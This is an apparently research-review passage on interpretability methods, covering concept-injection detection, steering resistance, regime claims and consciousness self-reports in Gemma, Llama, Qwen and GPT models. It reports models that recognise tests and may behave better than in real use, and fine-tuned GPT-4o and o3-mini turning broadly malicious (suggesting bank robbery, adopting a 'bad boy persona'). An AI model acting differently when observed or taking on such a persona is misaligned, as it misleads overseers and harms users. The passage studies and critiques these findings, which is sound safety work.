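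After a null result, I would try a much larger ablation before searching for more features. You could reset every feature at the layer to its unsteered value, or replace the output of a whole MLP. If that stops the behaviour, you can narrow the edit step by step.

### Gate features in Gemma 3 27B

Macar and colleagues studied the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, which made almost no false reports. To make a vector for each of 500 concepts, they took the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. They multiplied the vector by 4 and injected it at layer 37 of 62. The model detected about 38% of injections on average, with rates ranging from 100% for garlic to 0% for silk. It made no false reports with trial numbers from 1 to 10, but some higher numbers caused them, and "Trial 30" reliably made the model report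 apples.

They looked for the mechanism with transcoders. A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but its encoder reads an MLP's input and its decoder predicts the MLP's output:

MLP(x) ≈ W_dec f(x) + b_dec

An SAE describes what is in a vector at one point, while a transcoder approximates a step of the model's computation, which makes transcoders useful for tracing connections between layers. If the dot product of an earlier feature's decoder direction and a later feature's encoder weights is negative, the earlier feature directly suppresses the later one. McDougall and colleagues released Gemma Scope 2 partly to support this kind of circuit analysis.

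Macar and colleagues first ranked features by how much they directly promote "Yes" over "No":

score = activation × w · (u_Yes − u_No)

Here w is the feature's decoder direction, and u_Yes and u_No are the output-matrix vectors for the two words. The experimenters called the 200 features with the most negative scores gate candidates. The top candidate, feature 9959 at layer 45, tends to be active just before an emphatic "no". Its activation is highest without an injection and falls whether they add or subtract the concept vector.

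They then found many earlier features that become more active as the injection gets stronger and that suppress the gates. They called these features evidence carriers. In their account, the model answers "No" by default, but an injected vector activates the carriers, which suppress the gates and allow the model to answer "Yes".

To test this, they edited the features at the last token of the prompt. This avoids any effect of the answer's own words. They used 100 concepts with ten trials each:

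| Intervention | Detection without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Inject, but reset the gates to unsteered values | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| No injection, but patch in the gates' steered values | About 0% | At most 25.1% |
| Inject, but reset 441,000 carriers | 38.6% | 13.8% |
| No injection, but patch in the carriers' steered values | About 0% | About 10.5% |

The changes are far too large to be noise, and they suggest that the gates are partly necessary and partly sufficient. But the necessity result is less surprising because the gates were selected for promoting "No". Restoring their activations therefore pushes the answer towards "No" whether or not they have a special role in detection.

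As a control, the researchers reset the 200 features that most promote "Yes", and detection hardly changed, so a direct effect on the answer is not enough to produce the result. This control would be more convincing if these features and the gates had direct effects of similar size. Another useful test would be to reset the gates while asking a question whose answer is obviously yes. If the model then wrongly answered "No", the gates would have a general role in denial.

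Other evidence makes it hard to explain detection as a simple push towards "yes". For 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection both when steered from the first concept towards the second and when steered in the opposite direction. If steering worked only by pushing the activations along one "yes" direction, at most one of the two directions could have produced a report.

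The carrier result is much harder to interpret. The researchers used 262k-feature transcoders for 24 layers, or about 6.3 million features, so the 441,000 carriers are about 7% of them. Resetting that many features may come close to undoing the injection. The result is evidence that the carriers collectively matter, but it provides very little evidence about any one of them.

An ablation can also remove a behaviour by pushing the model off-distribution and damaging it. The reset gates had normal activations, but the model would never normally combine them with the rest of a steered activation. The language model that judged the answers counted incoherent ones as failures to detect, so this kind of damage would have looked like evidence that the gates were necessary.

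Damage probably explains little of the fall in this case. The researchers also ran trials where they began the model's answer for it, with text saying that it detected a thought, and let it name the concept. It named the right one on 57.7% of trials before the gate ablation and 46.2% afterwards. If the ablation had made most answers incoherent, this score would have fallen much further.

A test without transcoders gives similar evidence. When the researchers replaced the whole MLP output at layer 45 with its unsteered average, detection fell from 39.0% to 24.2%. They found no comparable effect from any MLP in the base version of Gemma 3 27B. This is useful because the weaker gate pattern in the base model could have come from a poor fit, since the researchers had used the chat model's transcoders there.

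These experiments measure what the model reports, which depends on more than what it can detect. In an experiment with a weaker injection, Macar and colleagues also removed a direction associated with refusals. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose only from 0% to 7.3%. So for many of the original "no" answers, the model had information about the injection but didn't report it. An ablation could lower the reporting rate without affecting this information.

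### Gate heads

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues questioned two parts of this method. A transcoder is a separately trained approximation, so its features may differ from the model's own computation. A language model's judgement of free-form answers may also be unreliable. They therefore studied the model's own attention heads and used a task that needs no judge.

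The prompt lists ten labelled tokens, and the researchers inject a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model has to answer with the label of the affected token or with "none", and the researchers score only the first token of the answer. Averaged over six sets of labels, Gemma 3 12B gave the correct label on 66% of trials with an injection and correctly answered "none" on 88% of trials without one.

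They trained a mask to choose 32 attention heads, about 4% of the total, that together control whether the model reports a position. They trained one mask for suppressing reports and another for producing them, then tested both on new concepts and new tokens. These are the results for Gemma:

| Intervention at the last prompt token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inject, but restore the heads' clean outputs: "none" answers | 23.8% | 80.7% |
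| No injection, but patch in the heads' steered outputs: position reports | 12.2% | 62.6% |

Replacing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers had a smaller effect on the validation data. Full injection produced position reports on 76.2% of trials, a stronger sufficiency result than the one for gate features.

Two "router" heads, both at layer 29, help determine which position the model reports. The researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one token with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The model's answer matched the router heads' token on 40.1% of trials and the gate heads' token on 4.9%.

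This seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which no individual attention head mattered much and removing whole attention layers one at a time had little effect. But the heads that Zou and colleagues used to suppress reports are spread over eight layers. If they can partly replace one another, removing a single layer would leave enough of them to produce the report. The tasks also differ, because to report a position the model has to carry information from the affected token to the end of the prompt, and only attention moves information between tokens. I think the new results add a missing part to the gate account rather than refute it, but testing the gate features and gate heads on the same task would be a better check.

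Both the injections and the concepts were unusual. The researchers injected a vector into Gemma at layer 0 that was five times as long as the original activation. If the vector were orthogonal to that activation, the result would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with the original. They also searched the vocabulary for concepts that the model could locate well and kept the best 300. The accuracy figures therefore don't apply to typical concepts or to the weaker steering that most experiments use.

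Zou and colleagues argue against generic anomaly detection because Gemma never located random directions of the same length. It reported a position on 4.6% of these trials, compared with 6.7% of clean ones. But Zou and colleagues selected the concepts for success, and not the random directions, so the comparison favours the concepts. Even a fair comparison wouldn't fully answer Singh and colleagues, because a model could respond only to meaningful concepts and still be unable to tell whether a concept came from a vector or from the prompt.

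### Steered models that correct themselves

The third experiment, in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used practical questions, such as how to organise a closet, instead of questions about steering. The researchers steered the model with an SAE feature unrelated to the question. Sometimes the model began off topic, wrote something like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. The researchers saw no restarts in 7,892 unsteered answers from the models they tested.

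Gemma 2 offers few restarts to study. The 2B, 9B and 27B chat models restarted in at most 1.2% of answers, and the 2B model did so five times in 4,948. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so it may have missed answers in which Gemma returned to the topic without announcing it. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track raised Llama's restart rate to 31.7%. A similar instruction might make the effect of an ablation easier to measure in Gemma, although the instruction had less effect on smaller models.

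To find features that might cause restarts, the experimenters shuffled Llama's normal answers so that each one followed the wrong question, then compared them with the correctly matched answers. This gave 26 features. Zeroing them had these effects:

| Condition | Restarts | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected features zeroed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
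| 26 random features zeroed (three sets) | 7.9% | 4.2% |

All percentages are shares of all answers. Restarts fell by 1.9 points, with a margin of error of about 1 point if the trials are independent, so the fall is probably real. Zeroing random features with similar activation frequencies and strengths didn't reduce restarts, although three sets give only a rough idea of how much the effect can vary. The average score of the model's first attempt barely changed (26.3 before and 27.4 after), so there was no sign of general damage.

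The results on 20 new prompts are much weaker evidence. Restarts fell from 9.6% to 5.9%, but that was only from 23 to 14, which could easily be chance. The features also don't seem to form a simple off-topic detector. Eight of the 26 had been more active on matched answers than on shuffled ones, yet zeroing only those eight reduced restarts to 4.6%, while zeroing the other 18 reduced them to 5.4%.

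The ablation removed about a quarter of restarts, whereas resetting the gates in Gemma 3 27B removed about three quarters of detections. The behaviours are too different to compare directly, but the way the features were selected may partly explain the gap. Macar and colleagues chose features by their direct effect on the answer. The steering-resistance and Gemma 3 4B experiments used features selected by differences in activation, which Guo and colleagues found to predict a feature's effects poorly.

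Another weakness is that the Llama SAE was trained on layer 50, but the experimenters added its decoder directions at layer 33 because this gave clearer results. A direction may not have the same meaning 17 layers earlier. Restarts don't depend on this mismatch, since vectors made from Wikipedia articles at layer 33 produced successful restarts at a similar rate (3.6%). But if the ablation also took place at layer 33, the encoder received activations unlike its training data, and the labels of the 26 features may be wrong.

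### What triggers the restart

The model might restart its answer because it detects the steering vector, or because its own off-topic text is in its context. The experimenters tested the second explanation with a prefilling control. They gave an unsteered model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of a steered answer as the start of its own answer and let it continue.

The unsteered model restarted 7.0% to 13.5% of the time, depending on the length of the off-topic text, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer. With steering on throughout, the model restarted in 2–3% of answers to the same prompts, and only about half of those restarts helped. The steered rate is probably too low, because the selection left out prompts on which the model had corrected itself early. The unsteered result still shows that off-topic text can trigger a restart without steering.

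In answers with a restart, the 26 features were on average 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in answers without one. They may have been responding only to the off-topic text, which the two-by-two comparison of text and steering could check. Zeroing the features in the unsteered, prefilled model would be a more direct test. If restarts fell by a quarter there too, the features would be contributing to ordinary self-correction rather than to anything specific to steering.

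The text may not explain everything that happens after the restart. The vector is still pushing the model off topic, yet the second attempt often stays on topic. To see whether on-topic words were enough to keep it there, the experimenters gave the steered model an on-topic beginning from an unsteered answer, as long as the text that had followed the restart. They then scored the continuation. With 447 episodes, the average scores out of 100 were:

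| Text scored | Average |
|---|---|
| Steered answer with no prefix | 8.7 |
| Steered continuation after an on-topic prefix | 30.4 |
| What the steered model wrote after its own restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic prefix accounts for a little under half of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5. The study suggests the rest could come from the correction's particular wording or from internal mechanisms that counteract the vector.

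I think selection could also account for a good part of the difference between the averages. The study defines steering resistance as a restart that improves the answer, so the 54.5 seems to come from text chosen partly because it was good. The other two averages come from new answers that didn't have to pass this test. It would be fairer to return to the end of each correction phrase, generate several new continuations with steering on, and average all their scores, including the failures.

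## Judging a claim that the model has entered a different regime

Ablation and patching can show that a feature contributes to a behaviour. People who steer models often want to say more, for example that the model has taken on a persona, entered an introspective mode or realised that it is being tested. These are claims about a regime, and they can be wrong even when every feature involved has passed its causal tests.

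### What a regime claim adds

"This feature fell and the model gave fewer disclaimers" describes two changes. Calling this a new regime adds three claims. The first is that most of the change happens within a narrow range of steering strengths, with fairly stable behaviour on either side. The second is that the new behaviour persists, so it should also appear on prompts that weren't used to find it, at neighbouring strengths and later in the answer. The third is that separate measures will agree. If the model has taken on a persona, for example, you would expect its wording, choices and later-layer features to change together.

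You can use text you have already generated to test whether changes occur together in individual answers. Suppose that at some strength half of the answers say "we" instead of "I", and half contain no disclaimer. If both changes belong to one regime, nearly 50% of the answers will have both properties and nearly 50% will have neither. If steering shifts the two independently, only about 25% will have both. The answers compared have to be responses to the same prompt, because differences between prompts can also make two measures rise and fall together.

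### Explanations that don't need a regime

| Explanation | Why it can look like a regime | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth response to strength | A steady push can make percentages jump | A jump that is still there in the log odds, at the same strength for several measures |
| Breakdown of the output | Many measures change at once when text falls apart | Answers as varied as unsteered ones, and normal performance on unrelated tasks |
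| The model following its own text | One odd sentence leads to more like it | A difference between steered and unsteered runs on identical text |
| The injected direction read back | The encoder detects the vector and returns new features | Features that don't appear when you add the vector to unsteered activations at the reading layer |
| A dictionary artefact | A threshold turns a gradual rise into a step | The same boundary in a probe on the raw activations and in an SAE trained from another seed |

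The smooth response is the easiest to mistake for a switch. Suppose steering adds to the log odds of a behaviour at a constant rate, as in the model that Bigelow and colleagues fitted:

log odds = −4 + 0.04c

At steering strengths of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200, the behaviour appears in 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98% of answers. The log odds rise by about 2 at every step, even though a plot of the percentages seems to show a switch near 100. A second behaviour that starts from a different rate at strength 0 would usually reach 50% at a different strength. If several behaviours reach 50% at the same strength, a shared regime becomes more plausible.

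Persistence is harder to test because a steered model's own words can keep a behaviour going. A transformer carries forward only the text and the stored attention results that it computed at earlier tokens. To separate their effects, you can steer for 100 tokens, switch the vector off and continue the answer twice, once with the stored results and once after the unsteered model has recomputed them from the text. If the continuations behave alike, the text is enough to explain the persistence. If they differ, steering left something in the stored results that affects behaviour. This could still be a trace of the vector rather than a new regime, so it is worth repeating the test with a random vector and checking whether the difference fades.

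### The steering grid

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran the broadest published test of how a feature's effect changes with steering strength and with the other features steered alongside it. They arranged the test as a grid. The columns are steering strengths, and the rows are a single feature, several features together, and random directions that distort the residual stream by the same amount. Researchers usually check a label by steering one feature at one typical strength, which covers a single cell of this grid.

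The experiments used Qwen3 1.7B, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the steering tests used three introspective questions, such as "What's a question that fascinates you?", and three practical tasks: giving a tomato soup recipe, explaining how a car engine works, and giving instructions for changing a tyre.

#### One feature at several strengths

On Gemma they steered with feature 3997 at layer 20, whose label concerns the model's disclaimers about being an AI and its comparisons with humans. These are the results for the introspective questions, with 36 answers at each strength. Word variety is the number of different words divided by the total, relative to unsteered answers:

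| Strength | −400 | −200 | −100 | 0 | +100 | +200 | +400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a disclaimer | 3% | 61% | 78% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 56% |
| Speaks as "we" | 100% | 100% | 86% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Word variety | 0.36 | 0.98 | – | 1 | – | 0.89 | 0.51 |

When steered at −200, the model used a collective "we" in every answer, as in "We could say we'd go with the concept of 'generative AI'", and its text was about as varied as unsteered text. The label doesn't suggest this effect, so the experiment is good evidence that a label based on activating texts can miss a coherent behaviour.

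The evidence for a change of regime is weaker. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen write that the "we" voice replaces the disclaimer, but at −200 all 36 answers used "we" and 22 still contained a disclaimer. At −100, at least 23 of the 36 must have had both. Mutually exclusive regimes shouldn't blend like this. The disclaimer count may be too high, because the detector matches phrases such as "language model" anywhere in an answer, but a blend is still the natural reading.

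One informal definition of a mode switch is a response that changes direction as steering strength increases, with coherent text at the turning point. Between −200 and +200, where Gemma's text is coherent, the disclaimers only rise and the "we" voice only falls. The disclaimers change direction at +400, where word variety has halved. A smooth push away from "I, as an AI" and towards "we" as strength decreases could explain everything in the coherent range. A finer sweep between −100 and 0, where the "we" voice changes most, would show whether there is a boundary between modes.

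The Qwen counterpart is feature 26221, which also has a label about AI disclaimers. It does change direction, but the text is much worse. These results come from 96 answers at each strength to questions such as "Are you sentient?":

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |
| Word variety | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
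| Free of heavy repetition | 29% | 90% | 93% | 13% | 0% |
| Caught by the repetition detector | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

At +500, Qwen began to write like a contemplative philosopher ("I am deep in contemplation and introspection"). Introspective words rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. But 84 of the 96 answers were heavily repetitive, so breakdown is a serious rival explanation for those.

Two other Qwen features show, for comparison, what an ordinary response and a plain breakdown look like. Turning up feature 22082, labelled as being about humans creating art, raised the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary from 0% at −1000 to 50% without steering and 99% at +500. The share fell to 92% at +1000, where some answers had begun to loop. Feature 2932, labelled as metaphysical questions, seemed to change direction. The share rose from 3% to 49% without steering and 51% at +500,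 then fell to 1% at +1000. But 89% of the answers at +1000 were word loops or nonsense, and without reading them you might have counted the drop as a second regime.

#### Features that are harmless to suppress one at a time

The researchers then suppressed three Qwen features together: the disclaimer feature, one for philosophy of mind, and one for wonder and the cosmos. Their directions are nearly at right angles. Suppressing any one at −500 left the practical tasks intact, but suppressing all three at −500 each produced texts that kept the layout of a recipe or a set of instructions and filled it with invented codes, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+".

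Part of this effect comes from the size of the push. The three directions add up to a vector of length 1.91, so the combined strength is about 955 rather than 500. The fairer comparison is with one feature at −1000, or with random directions of that size:

| Condition on Qwen | Placeholder text | Caught by the repetition detector | Word variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features at −500 each | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
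| One feature at −1000 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions at −1000 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |

The 7 and the 6 are counts of placeholder text only and leave out other damaged answers. Random directions triggered the repetition detector twice as often as the three features did. The experiment therefore shows that directions of the same size can damage text in different ways, not that random directions are harmless.

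The difference in placeholder text is probably real. On the recipe alone, it appeared in 4 of 12 answers with the three features and 2 of 400 with random directions. Three of the six cases from random directions were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)". Five other sets of three features, with nearly the same combined length, gave no placeholder text in 360 answers, although they caused more repetition. The researchers had chosen the features in these sets because they were active on practical tasks but not specific to philosophical answers. But the 72 answers came from only six prompts, so they are less informative than 72 independent answers, and two of the prompts produced six of the seven cases.

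On Gemma, turning up three features by 200 each, for a combined length of 345, caused loops in 21 of 36 practical answers. Random directions of the same length caused loops in 2 of 120. Feature 3997 alone caused no loops at 200, but at 400, which is close to the combined length, it caused them in 14 of 36 answers. The difference between 14 and 21 could be due to chance. On Llama, suppressing three features caused loops in 5 of 24 practical answers, one feature at a matching size caused them in 3 of 24, and random directions caused none in 120. The evidence that feature directions can do more damage than random ones is therefore much stronger than the evidence that features have a special effect when combined.

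You can also mislabel an effect that beats a random control. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* reports that ablating 200 selected features had a far larger effect than ablating random sets. The effect looked like better-calibrated refusals but, as the title suggests, was actually increased hallucination.

#### What repetition detectors miss

The study's standard detector flags an answer if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word six times in a row or repeats a character 21 times in a row. It misses text that repeats whole phrases. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen turned up the three Qwen features by 500 each, the detector flagged none of the practical answers, but word variety was only 0.35 of normal and every answer contained heavy repetition. Measuring word variety also misses some failures. When they turned the same features down by 1000 each, word variety was 0.95 of normal,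 even though the detector flagged 31% of the answers.

Filtering steered answers by their probability under the unsteered model tends to keep broken text and discard real mode switches. The researchers set a rule in advance for finding mode switches and applied it to 50 Qwen features across 12,000 answers. It required an answer's average surprise per token to stay below twice the baseline. The rule flagged one feature, whose steered output was strings like ", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings". This text passed at 1.3 times the baseline, while the contemplative voice failed at 6.8 times because a real change of style is improbable under the unsteered model.

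#### How far three models carry

I expect the methodological lessons to apply to Gemma 3. Word variety is worth measuring on any model, and feature directions differed from random ones in all three models tested, including Llama, the only one with an SAE trained on the chat model. This larger model also had a more usable range. Turning up its top feature put that feature's characteristic vocabulary about AI and science into 50–80% of practical answers without reducing word variety.

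The study provides much weaker evidence about how often steering creates a new regime. The screen of 50 features found no convincing case, but Qwen's text was already repetitive at the strengths that changed its style, so there was little chance of finding one. All the features came from a search based on introspective questions, and features for coding or refusals may behave differently. The evidence for a switch also comes entirely from the text. Reading features at a later layer could show whether anything inside Gemma changes abruptly when the "we" voice appears.

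### Evaluation awareness in Gemma 3 27B

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so researchers want to detect this recognition and remove it. In a 2026 forum post, one researcher described trying to do both with Gemma Scope 2 features in Gemma 3 27B.

The researcher found features for a concept by comparing pairs of phrases that differ in the concept but share most of their words. For the intent to murder, one pair was "I unplugged his life support" and "I unplugged his console". The researcher used ten pairs, each in a different language, and kept the features that distinguished the two phrases in every pair. This removed features for English, for unplugging and for most individual words. The researcher used the same method to find features for evaluation awareness.

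The researcher then summed the activations of these features on four scenarios designed to make Gemma misbehave. The more contrived the scenario, the higher the sum. They had ranked the scenarios by realism beforehand and made them equally long, which rules out after-the-fact ranking and differences in length as explanations. Steering the features down also led to what the post describes as more honest behaviour, without breaking the answers. Steering the murder features, by contrast, broke the answers before the murder rate came close to zero.

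With only four scenarios, a random score would match the ranking about 4% of the time, because four items have 24 possible orders. Any property that increases as scenarios become more contrived would also match it. Artificial scenarios may contain more dramatic wording, more explicit instructions or less everyday detail, and a feature for any of these could track realism even if the model had no representation of being in a test. A better experiment would use many scenarios, each in a realistic and a contrived version, and would vary the dramatic wording separately.

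Even if the features represent suspicion, a sum of their activations that rises as scenarios become more contrived is evidence of a graded estimate, not of a boundary between a model that believes in the scenario and one that doesn't.

The most important objection to the steering result, which the researcher raises, is that steering may change more than evaluation awareness. Removing that awareness is meant to show how Gemma would behave if the scenario were real. If steering changes other things too, the experiment instead shows how "this entirely different model" would behave in a test. The fact that Gemma stays coherent doesn't answer this objection, because a coherent model can still have different values or a different willingness to comply.

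Two changes would make the experiment more informative. First, the researcher could clamp the features to their values in a matched realistic scenario instead of lowering them by a fixed amount, which would keep the edit closer to what happens naturally. Second, they could apply the same edit to ordinary requests that give no reason for suspicion. If Gemma's answers to those requests also change, the edit has done more than remove evaluation awareness.

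### Persona features in emergent misalignment

OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment supports its claim much better, partly because the behaviour doesn't depend on a steering vector. Training on bad advice in one field made GPT-4o malicious in others. Wang and colleagues used 6,000 examples of bad advice for each field and tested the models on 44 unrelated questions. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on good advice in the same fields did not have this effect.

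They narrowed down the SAE's 2.1 million features in steps:

1. They measured how much each feature's average activation on the 44 questions rose after training, and kept 1,000 candidates with large increases.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent.
3. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment.
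4. They steered the misaligned models away from these features, and misalignment fell.

The final ten features make the original model misbehave, which is unsurprising because the third step selected them for doing so. The suppression result is more convincing because it tests the features in the opposite direction, in models whose misalignment came from training. The activations of the "toxic persona" feature on a single prompt were also enough to separate the misaligned models from the others.

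An injected direction can't explain that separation, because no direction was injected. The separation is also unlikely to be a quirk of one training set, since it held across several fields. The coherence cap makes breakdown an unlikely explanation for the steering results, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's audit is a reason to measure word variety as well.

Related evidence comes from text that the SAE played no part in selecting. In separate experiments, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. The model also became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a different character, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". The SAE was used on a different model, so this doesn't confirm that the toxic persona feature was active in o3-mini. But it makes "persona" a more reasonable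 description than if the word came only from a feature's label.

The evidence is therefore good for persistence and agreement, but not for a boundary. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect training data, misalignment depended on the fraction that was incorrect, and the toxic persona feature sometimes rose before any problem appeared in sampled answers. Both results are compatible with a gradual change that becomes visible only when it is large enough. The change is also easy to reverse, since further training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. I would call this a broad and lasting disposition with a known internal marker, but it is still unclear whether it is a separate regime or one end of a continuum.

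### Reports of subjective experience

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, use the word "regime" for the effect of a prompt that tells a model to "focus on any focus itself", to feed its output back into its input and to avoid "abstract, third-person explanations". They then asked the model what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. They ran 50 trials on each of seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Six of the models reported an experience in 66–100% of trials, compared with 0–2% after control prompts about Roman history or consciousness as a concept, or with no earlier prompt. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, reported one in every trial after the self-referential prompt, but also in every trial with no earlier prompt, in 82% after the history prompt and in 22% after the prompt about consciousness.

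#### Steering with deception features

To find out whether these reports were roleplay, they steered Llama 3.3 70B with SAE features labelled as deception and roleplay. After the self-referential prompt, they asked "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" and told the model to answer honestly. They ran 50 trials per condition, each time choosing two to four features at random and turning them all down or all up. Llama said it was conscious in 96% of trials with the features turned down and 16% with them turned up.

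They argue that if the claims were roleplay, more roleplay should produce more of them. It produced fewer, so perhaps the model is playing a part when it denies being conscious. To check that the features are related to honesty, they ran TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model's truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up. The same steering had little effect on requests for violent, sexual or political content, which is evidence against a general loosening of safety training.

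The effect is large, but its interpretation depends heavily on the labels. One of the six features is labelled as instructions to maintain roleplay "by concealing artificial nature". If the label described the feature's effect, turning the feature up should make Llama hide that it is a machine. With the features turned up, Llama instead gave answers such as "I am a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness". This fits the grid study's finding that a label can describe the texts that activate a feature without predicting what steering with that feature does.

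The TruthfulQA result would be better evidence about honesty if it compared the steered models with the unsteered one. The scores of 0.44 and 0.20 could mean that turning the features down made Llama more truthful, or that turning them in either direction made it less truthful and turning them up did more harm. The 96% and 16% figures have the same problem because they also compare two steered models. Steering random feature sets of the same size as a control would make both results easier to interpret.

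Berg and colleagues also argue that the effect is specific to self-reference, because steering produced no claims of experience after any of the control prompts. A smooth response to steering can also explain this. Steering that adds 3 to the log odds raises a probability of 50% to 95%, but raises 0.1% only to 2%. In 50 trials, 2% would typically mean no claims or one. The features could therefore have the same effect on the log odds after every prompt and still seem to work only where the probability of a claim was already near 50%.

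#### Convergence on the same words

In another experiment, Berg and colleagues asked each model to describe its current state in five adjectives. Different models gave more similar answers after the self-referential prompt than after the history prompt (the average cosine similarity between text embeddings was 0.657 versus 0.628). The researchers suggest that the models may be converging on a shared "attractor state".

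The prompt is a simpler explanation. It contains the words "self-referential", "focus", "present" and "disciplined", and four of the five adjectives in the Gemini 2.5 Flash example ("Focused, Present, Recursive, Self-referential, Disciplined") come almost directly from it. Instructions to avoid third-person explanations also rule out the usual way of denying experience, which is to describe the model from the outside. A useful control would ask for the same inward-looking, first-person style about something the model plainly isn't doing, such as running a race.

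#### Replies

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, tested the idea that models secretly believe they are conscious. They trained classifiers on residual stream activations to detect whether a model takes the answer to a question to be yes. The training questions had known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. In some runs, they told the model always to say "Yes" or always to say "No", so that the classifier couldn't succeed just by predicting the model's next word. They then asked about consciousness in humans, in language models generally and in the model itself.

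Eight Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models, with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters, generated text stating that humans were conscious and the models were not. The classifiers gave no clear evidence that these denials were untruthful, which directly challenges the idea that ordinary denials are deceptive. However, the models did not first receive the self-referential prompt, and the closest Llama model was 3.1 70B, not 3.3. Classifiers trained on statements about bruises and other plain facts may also fail on such an unusual question.

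A comment on the essay *claude and performative uncertainty* lists possible reasons for the conflict between the two studies. One, suggested by Kaiser and Enderby, is that steering the deception features may move the model "to a different belief state", so that it starts to represent itself as sentient instead of ceasing to lie about it. This is the same objection as in the evaluation-awareness experiment. You could test it by running the truth classifiers on Llama 3.3 70B with and without steering. If turning the features down changed the answer while the classifiers' output stayed at "yes", that would support Berg and colleagues' reading. If both changed from "no" to "yes", the steering would have changed the belief too. The classifiers would have to pass the same test on plain facts while steering is on.

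*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues more generally that if steering the representation that leads to a self-report changes the report, this shows that the report depends on that representation, but not that it depends on the state the report describes. A model could also have learned from human authors to write about experience without representing this as a performance, in which case the roleplay features would have nothing to suppress. Berg and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

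#### A passport test

*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) comes closer to the agreement that a regime claim needs. Two of its three models are Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Steering towards claims of consciousness raised the models' average rating of their own consciousness by 4.57 points on a 10-point scale. It also raised their belief in God by 0.37 points on a scale from 1 to 6. Both changes are consistent with a more human outlook, but they don't establish that the models had adopted one.

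*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) tested this kind of vector on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B and added questions about things the models don't have, such as a passport or driving licence. In Qwen, the difference between adding and subtracting the vector was 3.5 points for mental attributes and 3.4 points for the things it doesn't have, on a scale from 0 to 9. General knowledge was unaffected. Nearly all the prompts used to make the vector were about mental attributes, so it had captured a tendency to say yes to any claim about the model itself.

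These are different models, so the result doesn't settle what happened in Gemma 2, but it shows how several measures can agree for an uninteresting reason. Asking Llama 3.3 70B whether it has a passport, with the deception features turned down, would be an easy and very informative addition to Berg and colleagues' experiment.

#### A more promising candidate

*the state of ai consciousness research*, a 2026 survey, describes forthcoming work by Berg, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that looks more like a search for a regime. When two copies of Claude talk to each other without a task, they usually end up discussing their own consciousness, and they often exchange blessings and then fall silent. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B don't do this by themselves, but they do when the researchers turn up features for sincerity. Turning up features for agreeableness or sycophancy doesn't have this effect.

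To test whether a pattern that develops over a long conversation persists, the researchers could turn the features off halfway through, recompute the stored results from the text, and see whether the conversation returns to normal. I suspect the text alone would keep the pattern going for a while, since each copy of the model is responding to the other's spiritual language. If a fresh, unsteered pair continued a copied transcript in the same way, that would show that the text is enough to sustain the pattern once the features have started it.

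### Grading the evidence

Each row of this checklist applies only to evidence that has passed the rows above it. The last row is necessary only if you claim that the new regime continues after steering stops.

| Grade | Evidence | What you can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Features with suitable labels rise during steering | The readout changed |
| Weak | The rise is larger than with random directions and unrelated features of the same length, and larger than when you add the vector at the reading layer | The model responds to this direction in particular |
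| Moderate | On new prompts, several measures change while word variety, unrelated tasks and plainly false claims such as owning a passport do not | Steering causes a coherent and fairly specific change |
| Strong | Those measures change at the same strength in a fine sweep, and in the same answers to a given prompt. A second SAE and a probe on raw activations show the same boundary | The model has two distinct ways of answering |
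| Very strong | The behaviour continues without the vector for longer than the text can explain, and resetting a small set of internal components ends it on every measure | The model entered a regime that outlasts steering, and you know part of what maintains it |

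## Whether simpler methods read or steer better

Many of the checks so far compare an SAE with a simpler method, such as a linear probe or a mean-difference vector. If the simpler method works as well, you may not need the SAE. In published comparisons, SAEs usually do worse than simpler methods at producing a behaviour or detecting a concept that you can name in advance. The case for using them is stronger when you don't know what to look for.

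### The alternatives

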